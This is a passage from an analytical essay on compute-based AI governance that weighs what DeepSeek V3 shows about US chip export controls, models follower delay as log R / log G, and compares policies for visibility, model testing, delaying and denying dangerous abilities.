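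V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6 × N × D rule puts its training compute at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold and less than a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Opponents of the controls took this as evidence that the controls had failed. A company without the best chips had produced models that people compared with the leading American ones, and had then released them publicly. The shortage may even have encouraged DeepSeek to find more efficient methods. Hwang had suggested in 2018 that a shortage of chips might have this effect.

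Supporters of the controls respond that American companies could legally sell H800s to China until the October 2023 rule, so V3 is better evidence of a gap in the first rule than of how well the stricter one works. The $5.6 million also leaves out earlier experiments and research, which can take more compute than the final run. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. Supporters also argue that an efficient method is more useful to a company with more chips, so American developers could apply DeepSeek's published methods on a larger scale.

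V3's efficiency was less surprising than the reaction suggested. The model came out 21 months after GPT-4. If the two were equally capable, a compute saving of a little over sixfold works out to almost threefold a year, which matches the cautious estimates of algorithmic progress. V3 was better than the original GPT-4 in many ways, so the true rate was probably higher, but not obviously outside the range researchers had measured. Part of the surprise may have come from DeepSeek publishing an unusual amount. Erben and colleagues note that it was the only developer of reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training methods or its use of compute.

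DeepSeek's models refute the strong claim that restricting the best chips keeps a determined developer from building capable models at all. They don't settle whether export controls slowed DeepSeek down. R1 also uses extra inference compute to answer questions, so a chip shortage might limit how many people DeepSeek can serve more than it limits the model's quality.

### What a gap in months can show

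People on both sides of this argument cite the gap between the leading models and their followers. Researchers usually measure it as the time a follower takes to match a leader's score. This measure depends on how fast the frontier is moving. A follower that is 7 points behind on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is six months behind if the frontier rises by 14 points a year, but 14 months behind if it rises by 6.

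Fast progress also makes a large disadvantage look small. Suppose that two developers use equally good methods, that the leader has R times as much compute, and that effective compute grows by a factor of G each year for both. The follower's delay in years is

delay = log R / log G

With fivefold annual growth in physical compute, G is 15 if algorithms improve threefold and 30 if they improve sixfold.

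| Leader's advantage in compute | Delay if algorithms improve threefold a year | Delay if they improve sixfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 2 months |
| 5 times | 7 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 10 months | 8 months |
| 100 times | 20 months | 16 months |

A gap of eight to ten months is what one would expect from a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute, so it is consistent with the controls having had an effect. It doesn't show that they worked, though, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

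The gap between Chinese and American developers doesn't show how much the controls slowed Chinese developers. Suppose the gap is ten months. The controls might have caused all of it. Or Chinese developers might have been ten months behind anyway, because they started later or had less money. Or the controls might have slowed them by 20 months, and distillation from American models made up half of that. These possibilities support very different policies.

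The gap between open and closed models is harder still to interpret as evidence about export controls, because both American and Chinese companies have released open models. A company can also hold back its best model, which makes the gap look longer than it is. A gap on one kind of task, such as finding security flaws, may reflect what each developer chose to train for. Developers that are behind will seem closer than they are if they tune their models to well-known benchmarks.

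The formula also assumes that everyone's compute grows at the same rate. If controls limited a follower's compute to doubling each year while the leader's grew fivefold, and both improved their algorithms threefold a year, the follower would take about 18 months to repeat each year of the leader's progress. The gap would widen by about six months for each of those years. The change in the gap over time is therefore more informative than its size at one moment, although better copying by the follower could hide the effect of the controls.

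The effect of chip controls is also delayed, because chips that a company bought before a rule took effect remain useful for years. Some restricted chips reach buyers despite the rules, and companies can rent others abroad. A small gap might therefore reflect weak enforcement, which is a reason to enforce the controls better or to abandon them, depending on what enforcement would cost. Comparing developers in the same country who had different access to chips would come closer to isolating the effect of chip access, but such developers probably also differ in money and talent.

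### Uses that ask less of compute

The lever claim covers several policies, and they don't all need compute to be equally decisive.

| Use of compute | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Seeing who may be developing advanced AI | most leading developers use a lot of compute |
| Choosing which models to test | few dangerous models fall below the threshold |
| Delaying an ability's spread | a developer with less compute takes longer to get it |
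| Denying an ability for many years | no cheaper method, released model or other source of chips becomes available |

Visibility depends the least on a close link between compute and capabilities. A government that knows who owns the largest clusters knows which companies to question, even if compute is a poor guide to how their models rank. Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments require these companies to test for dangerous abilities and share what they find. That would still be sensible if half of all progress came from better algorithms, because the same companies employ many of the people who discover them. The list of companies would be less complete if inference were spread over many sites, and it might omit a small company with a very good distilled model.

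Choosing which models to test requires a somewhat better proxy, regular updates, and a way to include models that the threshold misses. Many false alarms are acceptable if testing is cheap, but many missed dangers are not.

Even a short delay can be valuable if someone uses the time. Pilz and colleagues call the interval between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious people a "critical period". During it, a government could get DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders, or use the leading model to repair vulnerable software. An eight-month delay is long enough to build a defence that takes six months but would help little with one that takes five years, so estimates of how long the controls delay a country are of limited use without estimates of how long the defences take to build.

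Denying others an ability for many years requires far more control. The ability in the earlier example takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, and the requirement falls threefold a year. After five years it takes about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, which some 500 H100s could supply in a month. After ten years it takes 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about two months' work for a single H100. Algorithms may well not improve at that rate for a decade. If they did, a government that began by watching a handful of data centres would eventually have to control individual chips, including those that people had owned for years.
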